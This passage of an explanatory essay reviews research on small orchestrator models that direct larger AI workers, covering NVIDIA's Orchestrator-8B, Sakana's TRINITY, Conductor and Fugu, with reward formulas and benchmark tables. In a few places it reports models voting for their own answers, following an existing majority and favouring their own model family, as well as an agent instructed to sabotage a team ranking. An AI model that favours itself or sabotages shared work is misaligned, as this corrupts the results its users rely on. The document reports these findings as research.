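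The voting rules also affected the outcome. When the models could see who had written each answer, GPT-5 voted for its own answer 88% of the time instead of 81%, and ties rose from 14% of questions to 23%. When they could see earlier votes, the answer that received the first vote won 68% of the time instead of 54%, and some models cited the existing majority as a reason to join it. Tian and colleagues therefore hid authorship and earlier votes by default. People who knew how votes go wrong had thus supplied a small part of the system's competence in advance, through the rules.

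### Discussions that dilute expertise

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, left more of the coordination to the agents. Four models discussed each question for four rounds, with no assigned roles, and the majority of their final answers became the team's answer. The paper's main finding is that teams fall short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. "Best member" has a special meaning here, however. It is a different model for each question, chosen with hindsight because it got that question right. The more obvious comparison is with the single model that scored highest on the whole test:

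| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told whom to trust | Best member chosen for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |

On four of the five tests, the team was within 2 points of its best model. The 41.1% comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where (47.5 − 28) / 47.5 ≈ 0.41. The team did clearly worse than its best model only in mathematics, where two of the four members could solve fewer than 40% of the problems alone. Those two may have outvoted or misled the others.

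In another condition, the researchers told the team which member had the most expertise on each question. Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams fail mainly because they don't use their experts properly, not because they can't identify them. Their benchmark results don't support this very well. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap to the best possible score, so finding the right expert was the larger problem on these benchmarks. The researchers solved it by looking at which models had answered correctly, which no real orchestrator could do.

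Their conclusion fits a second set of experiments much better. In one, a team of four agents had to rank 15 items, such as oxygen and a heating unit, by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One agent, the expert, had NASA's reasons for the correct ranking. The score is the sum of each item's distance from its correct position, so lower is better, and a random ranking would average about 75. The expert alone scored 15. The team scored 25 whether or not it knew who the expert was, even though the instructions told everyone to start from the expert's ranking and avoid compromises. When all four agents had NASA's reasons, the team scored 16, so discussion did little harm by itself.

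In the transcripts, the expert explained that the heating unit was unimportant because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon, in spacesuits with their own temperature control. Another agent acknowledged this and then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams in which agents compromised more did worse on two of the three ranking tasks, and larger teams did worse than smaller ones. Compromising also protected teams from sabotage. An agent instructed to argue for the worst possible ranking did little damage, presumably because the others gave its opinion limited weight, as they had the expert's.

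The version most like a patchwork divided NASA's reasons among the four agents, so that each was an expert on different items. Even when every agent knew who was the expert on which items, the team scored 29, worse than the 16 scored by one agent with all the information. Together, the agents had the knowledge they needed, but they couldn't combine it into a good ranking. These teams used GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, and stronger agents might be better at deferring to one another. The experiment also divided information among generalists, whereas a true patchwork would divide skills among specialists, which might find each other's reasons much harder to follow.

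## NVIDIA's Orchestrator-8B: a small model directing larger ones

The small models that Pappu and colleagues tested had no training in working with other agents, and they made poor use of an expert among them even when they knew which one it was. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to work with other agents. Their Orchestrator-8B, developed mainly at NVIDIA, has 8 billion parameters and directs much stronger models, including GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in 2025. The system scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. GPT-5 scored 35.1% with search and code tools but no other models to call.

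This looks like a counterexample to the claim that an orchestrator must be as strong as its network. How good a counterexample it is depends on how much of the result came from the small model rather than from GPT-5.

### One turn at a time

Orchestrator-8B started as Qwen3-8B, one of the open models that Żywot and colleagues used. It works in a loop of up to 50 turns. On each turn it reasons in writing about what to do next, calls a tool and reads the reply. Some tools are ordinary, such as web search and a program that runs code. The others are language models, which the orchestrator calls in the same way. In the main tests, these models were GPT-5, the cheaper GPT-5-mini, two other general models and three models that specialise in mathematics or code.

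The orchestrator therefore plans, routes and integrates at run time, and nobody breaks the question into parts for it. No component is dedicated to checking.

The orchestrator gets help with routing from a written description of each model. Su and colleagues ran every model on ten training tasks and had another language model summarise its strengths and weaknesses. The description of Qwen3-32B, for example, lists strong biology and frequent mistakes with exact chemical names. An orchestrator that reads this can send a question about chemical names to a different model even if it can't answer the question itself, but it still has to recognise that the question is about chemical names.

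### The reward and the training step

Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Orchestrator-8B makes a group of attempts at each task. For every attempt, the training program records whether the answer was correct, what it cost, how long it took and how often the orchestrator called each tool. It rescales each of these quantities to run from 0 to 1 within the group:

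x′ = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Cost and time enter as negative numbers, so the cheapest attempt gets a 1 for cost and the dearest gets a 0. The user's preferences are a list of weights p between 0 and 1. Someone with confidential files might give a high weight to searching local documents and none to outside services. The reward for an attempt is

R = p₁x′₁ + p₂x′₂ + … if the answer is correct, and R = 0 if it is wrong.

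A wrong answer thus earns nothing, however cheap it was. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose a user gives accuracy a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5 and everything else a weight of 0. Four attempts at one question might turn out like this:

| Attempt | Answer | Cost | Rescaled cost | R | A |
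|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 10 cents | 0.8 | 1.4 | +1.30 |
| 2 | Correct | 30 cents | 0 | 1.0 | +0.65 |
| 3 | Wrong | 5 cents | 1 | 0 | −0.97 |
| 4 | Wrong | 25 cents | 0.2 | 0 | −0.97 |

The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.62. Training makes the model more likely to do what it did in attempts 1 and 2, especially attempt 1, and less likely to repeat the other two. To keep one lucky group from changing the model too much, the method maximises

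min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where ρ is the new probability of the model's output divided by the old one. If ε is 0.2, attempt 1 has no further effect once the model has become 20% more likely to repeat it.

If all four answers had been correct, the accuracy term would have no effect and the model would learn only to reduce cost. If all four had been wrong, the rewards would be identical and the program would discard the group.

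The reward includes no grade for the plan, so the orchestrator has to discover for itself which ways of splitting a task work. But other models contributed to its training. GPT-5 judged whether answers were correct, and a language model wrote about 4,000 practice tasks in ten domains, including medicine, railways and finance, each with a simulated database and a correct sequence of tool calls. The orchestrator could use a different sequence as long as it left the database in the same state and mentioned the required information.

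### How much the small model contributed

Su and colleagues also tested models that hadn't been trained to orchestrate, giving them only a prompt. The table shows the percentage of Humanity's Last Exam questions each model answered correctly. The last column gives the average number of calls each orchestrator made to GPT-5 per task, across this and two other benchmarks.

| Model | Alone, no tools | Alone, basic tools | As orchestrator | Calls to GPT-5 |
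|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 4.7 | 30.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 3.6 | 6.8 | 25.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.8 | 4.6 | 19.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.2 | 14.0 | 32.8 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7 | 19.8 | 34.6 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 23.4 | 35.1 | 21.2 | 2.7 |
| Orchestrator-8B | – | – | 37.1 | 1.6 |

Most of the improvement came before any training. Qwen3-8B went from 4.7% to 30.6% when it could call stronger models, and training added another 6.5 points. Among the six untrained orchestrators, those that called GPT-5 more often never scored lower than those that called it less. Their success seems to have depended largely on how often they passed the question to the best model available, which takes very little understanding of the question.

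Orchestrator-8B breaks this pattern, with the highest score and the fewest calls to GPT-5. It cost 9.2 cents per question, averaged over the exam and a second benchmark, compared with 27.6 cents for the untrained Qwen3-8B. On τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service tasks in telecoms, retail and air travel, it called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps and used cheaper models or tools for the rest. Training therefore taught the small model something about when it needed a strong worker, and this skill reduced cost more than it improved accuracy.

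GPT-5 did much worse as an orchestrator than alone with basic tools. It called GPT-5-mini, a weaker model from its own family, 5.6 times per task. Su and colleagues call this overuse of models from the same family self-enhancement bias. Llama-3.3-70B showed it even more plainly, calling another copy of itself 4.8 times per task. Su and colleagues also describe a bias towards the strongest model regardless of cost. In a pilot study on 300 exam questions, Qwen3-8B delegated to GPT-5 73% of the time, while GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5-mini 98% of the time.

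"Bias" is a harsh word for some of this. A weak model that sends very hard questions to the strongest model behaves sensibly if accuracy matters most. The prompt in the pilot also asked for the best results at the lowest cost, so GPT-5 may have chosen GPT-5-mini to save money, misjudging how much ability the questions required. Su and colleagues trained only the small model, and GPT-5 might have done better still after the same training, so the comparison doesn't show that small models make better orchestrators than large ones.

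### The size of the lead over GPT-5

Orchestrator-8B's lead over GPT-5 with basic tools is small on all three benchmarks. It scored 76.3% against 74.0% on FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each draw on several Wikipedia articles. The standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so the lead could be due to chance. On τ²-Bench it scored 80.2% against 77.7%. OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5 on that test, but Su and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

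The saving is much more convincing. Su and colleagues report that the system was 2.5 times as efficient as GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam. On average over the exam and FRAMES, it cost 9.2 cents per question instead of 30.2, and took 8 minutes instead of 20. Extra computation probably helped the teams in Anthropic's and Google's evaluations, but it can't explain this result, at least if we measure computation by its price.

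The exam scores are also about a year old. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, so a two-point lead over GPT-5 no longer puts a system at the frontier. The scores still matter for the objection because they show that a model that scored below 5% could direct a system that scored 37%.

### A weak orchestrator with a general worker

The orchestrator clearly did not need to be as strong as its network. Before training, Qwen3-8B with basic tools answered only about an eighth as many exam questions as the trained system. Training may have improved the model's own answers a little, but hardly enough to close that gap.

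The network's strength came mostly from its workers. Su and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving Orchestrator-8B a set of models that were absent from its training. The new set lacked GPT-5, and its strongest model was apparently Claude Opus 4.1. The network's score fell from 37.1% to 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 80.2% to 48.8% on τ²-Bench. Claude Opus 4.1 alone, with basic tools, scores 19.8% and 46.0% on these tests. With either set of workers, the network scored 2 or 3 points higher than its best worker.

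FRAMES is an exception. With the new workers, the network scored 73.8%, 10 points more than Claude Opus 4.1 alone, at less than half the average cost. This is the best evidence in the paper that a weak orchestrator can get better results from a group of models than any of them achieves alone. Some of the advantage may come from training, since Claude Opus 4.1 had only a prompt.

Even so, the system is a poor example of patchwork AGI. GPT-5 is a generalist and could do nearly everything the network did. The pool contained narrow specialists, but Orchestrator-8B hardly used them. It called the coding specialist 0.2 times per task and the two mathematics specialists 0.1 times between them. In practice, it directed a few general models at low cost, using them in place of GPT-5 whenever it could.

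Orchestrator-8B is itself a generalist. Su and colleagues say that its success on tasks unlike those in its training indicates "a high degree of general reasoning ability". This also fits the weaker version of the objection, that an orchestrator must have some competence in every domain. Like other small language models, Qwen3-8B was trained on a broad range of subjects before it was trained to orchestrate, so the experiment can't show whether an orchestrator needs that broad training.

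### How small an orchestrator can be

*SciOrch* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to scientific questions that include figures. Its orchestrator, also an 8B model, can call 16 commercial models. At each step it either writes a sub-problem for one of them or submits a final answer. It might have one model read a graph and another do the calculation.

On 240 test questions, the 8B model answered 27.5% correctly alone and 40.0% as an untrained orchestrator. After training it reached 56.7%, compared with 52.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best single model. Its average over five runs was 55.2%, so its lead over Gemini is uncertain. The untrained orchestrator scored 12.9 points lower than it would have by sending every question to Gemini, which shows that a weak orchestrator can make poor use of strong models.

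Guo and colleagues also used the same 176 training questions to train the 8B model to answer by itself. The better of their two methods raised its score by less than 4 points, while training it as an orchestrator raised the score by almost 17. The model learned to use other models' scientific knowledge much faster than it learned science, which supports Drexler's view that managing work in a field overlaps only partly with doing it.

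The test required fairly little generalisation, however, because its questions came from the same two collections as the training questions. For one collection, Guo and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of five frontier models had answered correctly, which helps any system that chooses among such models. The orchestrator also doesn't check facts, so if a worker confidently misreads a graph, the error can go straight into the answer.

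Guo and colleagues chose 8B partly because a 4B version "failed to emit valid decompositions" in early trials. They give no figures, and it isn't clear whether the smaller model planned badly or just couldn't produce the required format. This failure is weak evidence that 4B is too small in general, and Sakana AI has trained a far smaller router.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E3-ORCH*, provide an actual comparison of sizes. Their orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, splits it into subtasks, assigns each subtask to a worker and uses the results to choose the next goal. They trained a 3B and a 7B version, both with 7B workers:

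| Benchmark | 3B orchestrator | 7B orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 32.3 | 35.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 28.7 | 31.5 |
| MATH-500 | 85.4 | 90.4 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 66.7 | 70.2 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.0 | 62.7 |
| GAIA | 15.2 | 20.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.1 | 7.8 |

The larger orchestrator scored 3 to 5 points higher every time. But the team led by the 3B orchestrator still did far better than one of its workers alone, even though the workers were larger than the orchestrator. With the same tools, the single worker completed 31.2% of the household tasks and 19.5% of the shopping tasks. However, the orchestrator had been trained on both kinds of task, while the single worker had no special training.

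Changing the workers had a much larger effect. Replacing the 7B workers with GPT-5-mini raised the score of the 7B orchestrator's team from 20.5% to 45.7% on GAIA and from 7.8% to 26.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. Żywot and colleagues had found almost no benefit from larger workers on GAIA, but their workers had smaller jobs than the workers here, which can take several steps with their tools.

The orchestrator again had help. Its instructions rank the workers by ability and cost, and tell it to pick the cheapest one that can do the job. This choice mattered little in the basic version, because the "weaker" and "stronger" workers were the same 7B model with different limits on how much text they could take in. Liu and colleagues later replaced one of them with a mathematics specialist, the closest they came to a patchwork. The system's scores on the three mathematics tests rose by only 0.2 to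 1.3 points.

### Writing the whole plan in advance

In another test, Liu and colleagues made the orchestrator plan the entire task at the start instead of one goal at a time. Performance fell by 6.0 points in mathematics, 5.8 in household and shopping tasks and 3.9 in research. An orchestrator that plans everything at the start can't adjust the plan to what the workers find, and a small model may also struggle to write such a long plan.

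A separate group, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOrch*, studied this difference directly. They took 650 office procedures that involve services such as Slack and Salesforce. A model either chose each action after seeing the result of the last one, or wrote a complete program beforehand, with branches and loops, which then ran without it. The workers here are software tools and not other models, so the test isolates the orchestrator's own skill. The score combines whether the run followed the procedure correctly and whether it left the right changes behind:

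| Model | Whole plan in advance | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 50.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | 59.9 | 68.4 |

A 4B model gets more than half the score of a frontier model when both work step by step, but it falls much further behind when both plan in advance. The gap between a model's step-by-step and advance-planning scores has shrunk from 41 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to under 9 for Claude Opus 5, but size alone doesn't close it. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 72B version was worse at advance planning than the 32B version.

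Most of the failures had little to do with understanding the job. When Qwen3-4B planned in advance, 62% of its attempts failed to produce a run that could be scored, compared with less than 0.1% when it worked step by step. Liu and colleagues then let models revise their plans after seeing how the plans ran. In the three models they examined closely, 93% of the improvement came from repairing invalid plans, typically ones with a wrong argument or a faulty reference to an earlier result. Giving models a list of errors from an automatic validator, without running the plan, achieved three-quarters of the same improvement. Something similar may have happened to the 4B model in SciOrch.

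Small models can also learn this skill. Training on 3,000 other procedures, each paired with its finished program, raised Qwen3-4B's score for advance planning from 13.8% to 27.2%, about the same as GPT-4o's score without such training. The average gain across five models was 12 points.

These tasks come with much of the decomposition already done. Each description lists the procedure's requirements in scrambled order, and the model has to work out the sequence and how data passes between steps. Someone at a company had already decided, for instance, that an approval must come before a payment. The results are good evidence that a small model can learn to turn known requirements into a working plan, but they provide little evidence about whether it could work out the requirements of a job that nobody had described.

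## Sakana's orchestrators: from a tiny router to a commercial product

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, trained an orchestrator called TRINITY that is less than a tenth the size of NVIDIA's Orchestrator-8B. TRINITY only chooses which worker acts next and in what role. Sakana's next design, Conductor, also splits up the task and writes the workers' instructions. The two used the same workers and many of the same tests, so comparing them gives some idea of what an orchestrator gains by planning as well as routing. In June 2026 Sakana launched two commercial products. Fugu builds on TRINITY, and Fugu Ultra builds on Conductor.

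### Why routing can take less than doing the work

Suppose a network has three specialists, in law, chemistry and bookkeeping, and its questions are split evenly among those fields. Each specialist correctly answers 90% of questions in its own field and 30% of the others. Alone, any one of them would score (90 + 30 + 30) / 3 = 50%.

Now add a router that sends each question to the right specialist with probability r. The network's score is

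0.9r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.6r.

If the router guesses, r = 1/3 and the network scores 50%, no better than one specialist. If it recognises the field nine times out of ten, the score rises to 84%. It might do this by noticing words such as "titration" or "depreciation", without being able to answer any of the questions.

The example assumes that every question belongs to one field. Suppose half of the questions have a part in each of two fields, and an answer counts only if both parts are right. A specialist that receives the whole question gets both parts right 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the time, if its errors on the two parts are independent. Even with perfect routing, the network would score only (90 + 27) / 2 = 58.5%. If something split the mixed questions correctly and sent each part to the right specialist, the network would get 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them right and score 85.5% overall. This kind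 of planning usually takes more understanding than recognising a question's field.

The router must also know who is good at what. A short test would settle this for the three specialists. To tell success rates p and q apart by two standard errors, each worker has to answer about

n = 4[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

questions. That is four questions if the rates are 90% and 30%, but 1,300 if they are 94% and 92%, and frontier models often differ by that little.

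### TRINITY: ten scores per turn

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator whose written output the system discards. It starts from Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. When such a model reads a text, it produces lists of numbers called hidden states, which it normally uses to predict the next word. TRINITY passes one hidden state of 1,024 numbers to a small added layer, the head, which computes ten scores, one for each of the seven available workers and three roles. Each score is a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers, so the head has 10,240 weights. Selfridge's Pandemonium scored letters in much the same way.

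The three roles are planning, working on the solution and checking it. On each turn the head picks a worker and a role. The worker receives the question, everything written so far and a short instruction for its role. For a problem about depreciation, one worker broke the task down, a second did the calculation and a third checked the answer. The process stops when a checker accepts the answer, or after five turns.

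The workers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and three smaller open models, one of them included both with and without reasoning. So a model much larger than TRINITY does the planning and checking, and TRINITY only decides when to request them. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, distinguishes routing from orchestration, the wider structure in which routing takes place. By that definition TRINITY is mostly a router, because Xu and colleagues had already designed the roles, the turns and the stopping rule.

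TRINITY learns by an evolutionary method. The training program makes about 32 slightly different copies of the adjustable parameters θ, tries each copy 16 times and ranks the copies by how often the final answer was right. It then moves θ towards the best ones:

new θ = θ + σD(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …).

Here z₁ is the random change that produced the best copy, z₂ the change that produced the second best, and so on. The weights w are larger for better copies, σ is the size of the step, and D scales each parameter separately. The method adjusts the head and a few thousand parameters inside the language model, fewer than 20,000 in total. The training uses no examples of good plans or good choices.

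Xu and colleagues tested the result on competition mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects (MMLU), general reasoning (RLPR) and programming (LiveCodeBench). They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version | Average score on the four tests |
|---|---|
| TRINITY | 70.4 |
| Without the planning role | 68.7 |
| Without any roles | 67.0 |
| With roles, but GPT-5 as the only worker | 66.0 |
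| With roles, but Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only worker | 63.0 |
| With roles, but Claude Sonnet 4 as the only worker | 61.1 |

The choice of worker was therefore worth about 4 points over always using GPT-5, and the choice of role about 3.

### How well simpler routers do

A much cruder router would have come close. In the versions with a single worker, GPT-5 was best at programming and MMLU, and Gemini was best at mathematics and RLPR. A rule with four entries, one for each test, would have averaged

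(59.5 + 83.1 + 90.7 + 43.0) / 4 = 69.1,

only 1.4 points less than TRINITY. This rule has the benefit of hindsight, since it uses the test scores to choose the worker. But TRINITY can easily identify the kind of question. Xu and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could tell from the hidden states which of the four tests a question came from, without any errors. Much of TRINITY's skill on these tests may thus consist of recognising four kinds of question and remembering which worker suits each.

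They also trained a simpler router on labelled examples. They ran all seven workers three times on about 7,000 questions, which took 147,000 calls, and trained the head to predict the best worker for each question. This router averaged 66.1%, about the same as the version that gave GPT-5 every role. Labelling the best choice at every turn of a longer exchange would have taken about 87 billion calls, which is one reason they used evolution instead.

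Some published routers did much worse with the same workers. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them on the same four tests. RouterDC, which learns to send each question to a single model, averaged 52.4%. MasRouter, which also chooses among human-designed team structures, averaged 56.9%. Sending every question to Gemini would have scored 64.1%.

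The third router, Smoothie, estimates which model is best without seeing any correct answers. One version picks a single model for all questions, presumably Qwen3-32B with reasoning, since their scores are identical. It averaged 56.4%, almost 8 points below Gemini. Another version picks a model for each question and did hardly better, averaging 56.5%. Smoothie apparently had trouble estimating which models were good at what. Sakana's researchers ran these comparisons with default settings, and the routers' inventors might have got better results. Even so, the comparisons show that a router can make a network perform worse than its best worker.

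### Conductor: writing the plan and the instructions

Conductor, a model trained from Qwen2.5-7B, reads a question and writes a complete workflow of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction in ordinary language, the number of the worker that will carry it out, and a list of the earlier results that worker may see. The last worker's answer goes to the user. For example, when asked for a program that counts certain sections of a list, Conductor assigned one worker to develop an efficient algorithm and another to implement it in Python.

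Conductor plans and routes. The last worker integrates the others' work, and a worker checks the result only if Conductor includes a step for it. The basic version can't change the plan once the workers have started.

Nielsen and colleagues trained it on 960 problems with the same reinforcement learning method used for Orchestrator-8B. A workflow that the program can't read gets a reward of 0, a readable one that leads to a wrong answer gets 0.5, and one that leads to a correct answer gets 1. Half of the reward is therefore for a valid plan, and invalid plans were the main reason the small models in *AgentOrch* did badly when they had to plan everything in advance.

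Conductor gets only the labels "Model 0", "Model 1" and so on for its workers, so it can't use anything in its training text about GPT-5 or Gemini. It has to learn their strengths from the rewards.

Both papers report results with each worker limited to 4,096 tokens per reply and as little reasoning as possible:

| Test | In the training? | Best single worker | TRINITY | Conductor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
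| MATH500 | Yes | 85.3 | 88.0 | 89.3 |
| MMLU | Yes | 91.5 | 91.6 | 93.1 |
| RLPR | Yes | 39.6 | 40.7 | 42.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Yes | 57.5 | 61.5 | 64.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | No | 46.7 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | No | 35.8 | 35.8 | 37.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | No | 75.3 | 76.8 | 81.3 |

Conductor leads TRINITY by 1 to 3 points on the four familiar tests and by an average of almost 8 on the three new ones. One would expect this if a router mainly learns which worker suits which kind of question, while a planner has a skill that carries over to new kinds. Ngo's argument about new tasks also predicts this pattern. But the evidence is thin. The largest difference in the table, on AIME, comes from only five of 30 questions, and the two orchestrators differ in size and training as well as in what they do.

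The limits on the workers also exaggerate what the networks add. When Nielsen and colleagues lifted those limits, GPT-5 alone scored 90.8% on AIME and Conductor scored 93.3%, a difference of about one question. Over all seven tests, Conductor averaged 77.3% and GPT-5 74.8%. A rule that picked the best worker for each test would have reached 75.8%. Conductor's small remaining lead may come partly from extra computation, since it makes three calls per question on average.

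Several further experiments help to show where Conductor's ability comes from:

- Nielsen and colleagues trained a version that chose the workers and the order of steps but could only tell each worker to "solve the user question". It averaged 70.5% on the four familiar tests, against 72.4% for the full Conductor. Most of the loss was in programming, where the questions contain many requirements.
- A 3B version learned to pick the same workers in the same proportions as the 7B version, but wrote less useful instructions and scored lower on LiveCodeBench. Routing seems to need less capability than writing a good brief.
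- Without four examples of successful workflows in its prompt, Conductor averaged 67.8%. The examples came from earlier training runs, and the researchers selected them for variety. Removing them did more damage than removing the custom instructions, so this small amount of advance competence mattered a good deal.
- With GPT-5 in every step, Conductor averaged 69.8% on the three new tests, with the workers' limits lifted. With all the workers it averaged 72.9%, and GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6%. Most of the improvement thus came from using different models.

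The researchers also replaced Conductor with frontier models, giving them only a prompt. With all seven workers available, GPT-5 did badly because it gave important jobs to weak models. It sometimes asked a small open model to do the final check, which then spoiled the format of the answer. With only the three strongest workers, GPT-5's average on four tests rose from 60.0% to 70.0%. Gemini reached 71.6% with the same three, and the trained Conductor reached 75.6%.

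More than four-fifths of Conductor's lead over Gemini comes from LiveCodeBench, which was in Conductor's training and on which it scored 83.9% to Gemini's 70.3%. The two were practically level on AIME and GPQA Diamond, which were new to both. The results are therefore weak evidence that a trained 7B model generally orchestrates better than a frontier model. The frontier models planned well enough, but unlike Conductor, they hadn't learned by trial and error that Claude Sonnet 4 was weak at the kind of programming LiveCodeBench tests. A written description of each worker, like the ones Orchestrator-8B receives, might have closed much of the gap.

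Nielsen and colleagues added two extensions. One lets Conductor read the final answer and write a new workflow if needed. This raised its average on the new tests from 61.9% to 63.0%, mostly because it switched to Claude and Gemini after GPT-5 did badly on BigCodeBench. The other trains Conductor with random selections of workers, so that it can work with any pool. Using only the open models, this version outscored Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under the token limits. This is the closest that Sakana's experiments come to a patchwork, because every worker was well below the frontier, though all of them were still generalists.

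### Fugu and Fugu Ultra

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company turned the two designs into products. A user sends a request to Fugu as if it were a single model, and Fugu delegates most of the work to a pool of frontier models that includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

Fugu keeps TRINITY's scoring head but drops the roles. It picks one worker for each input and passes the request on, which makes it almost as fast as using the worker directly. In a long task it can pick a different worker at every turn. Fugu Ultra writes workflows of up to five steps, as Conductor does. The coordination functions fall to different components in each design:

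| Function | TRINITY | Fugu | Conductor and Fugu Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A worker in the planning role | The chosen worker | The orchestrator |
| Routing | The orchestrator | The orchestrator | The orchestrator |
| Integration | Workers, from the transcript | The chosen worker | The last worker |
| Checking | A worker in the checking role | The chosen worker | A worker, if the plan includes a check |

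Fugu's training begins with a large collection of questions that have known answers. Sakana ran every worker several times on each question and turned the workers' average scores s into target probabilities:

p(worker j) = exp(s_j / τ) / [exp(s₁ / τ) + exp(s₂ / τ) + …].

If three workers succeed 100%, 50% and 0% of the time and τ is 0.5, the targets are 67%, 24% and 9%. Fugu learns to match these numbers, so when two workers are about equally good it doesn't have to treat one of them as wrong. Training then continues with an evolutionary stage on complete programming tasks, in which the workers edit files and run code. Sakana found that some models are good at proposing a plan but unreliable with tools, which single questions don't reveal. Sakana therefore learns which workers are good at what by measuring them extensively in advance.

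Fugu Ultra was trained with reinforcement learning, like Conductor. When a worker could see everything the previous one had done, it tended to follow the same path and add nothing. Within a workflow, workers therefore see only the results that Fugu Ultra shares with them, although they can see the tool calls from earlier workflows.

In some successful runs that Sakana describes, the workers do the most demanding coordination. In one, GPT-5.5 built a server for Python packages and confirmed that it was reachable. Fugu Ultra then had Opus 4.8 list the risks, and Opus found that the confirmation had come from a leftover process, not the new server. In another, two workers gave partly wrong answers to an obscure question about a computer game. Fugu Ultra chose Gemini to combine them, and Gemini worked out which part of each was right. Fugu Ultra had to assign a worthwhile check and choose a model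 that is good at trivia, but it did not have to find the faulty confirmation or correct the answers itself.

Neither product is a patchwork AGI, since the workers that plan, check and integrate are frontier generalists. Sakana's framework also allows the orchestrator to choose itself as a worker, so Fugu Ultra may answer some questions, or parts of them, on its own. *Fugu blends models task by task* reports that Sakana has not disclosed the orchestrators' size, so it is hard to judge how weak they are compared with their workers.

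### The claim of parity with the frontier

Sakana claims that its Fugu models outperform every publicly available model and stand "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. Neither was in the pool. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 three days after its launch, when the US government asked it to revoke foreigners' access, according to NDTV's *A Japanese AI System Reportedly Beat Claude 5 On Certain Benchmarks*.

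Sakana's own scores allow a comparison with the best of the three frontier workers on each test:

| Test | Fugu | Fugu Ultra | Best single worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 59.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 78.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 92.9 | 93.2 | 88.5 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 87.8 | 90.8 | 88.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 47.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 85.1 | 86.6 | 84.2 |
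| GPQA Diamond | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 60.1 | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 21.7 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| Long Context Reasoning | 74.7 | 73.3 | 74.3 |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 86.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| Average | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.8 |

Fugu Ultra beats the best worker on seven of the eleven tests, and its average lead across all eleven is 1.5 points. Its gains are largest in programming. Fugu scores a point less than a rule that used the best worker for each test. On SWE-bench Pro, Fugu would have scored 10 points higher by sending everything to Opus 4.8, if Opus does as well in Sakana's set-up as in Anthropic's. That is uncertain because most of the workers' scores come from the companies that made them, while Sakana deliberately used minimal software around its own models. This difference also makes Fugu Ultra's small leads uncertain.

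Sakana's other comparisons give mixed support. In one, each system ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu Ultra ended with an average error of 0.9774 and the best single model with 0.9781, a difference well within the variation between runs. Fugu Ultra had a much clearer lead in another comparison, where the systems wrote programs to work out the reading order of old Japanese letters with scattered characters. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Fugu Ultra scored 0.776, the best single model 0.642, and Fugu only 0.473.

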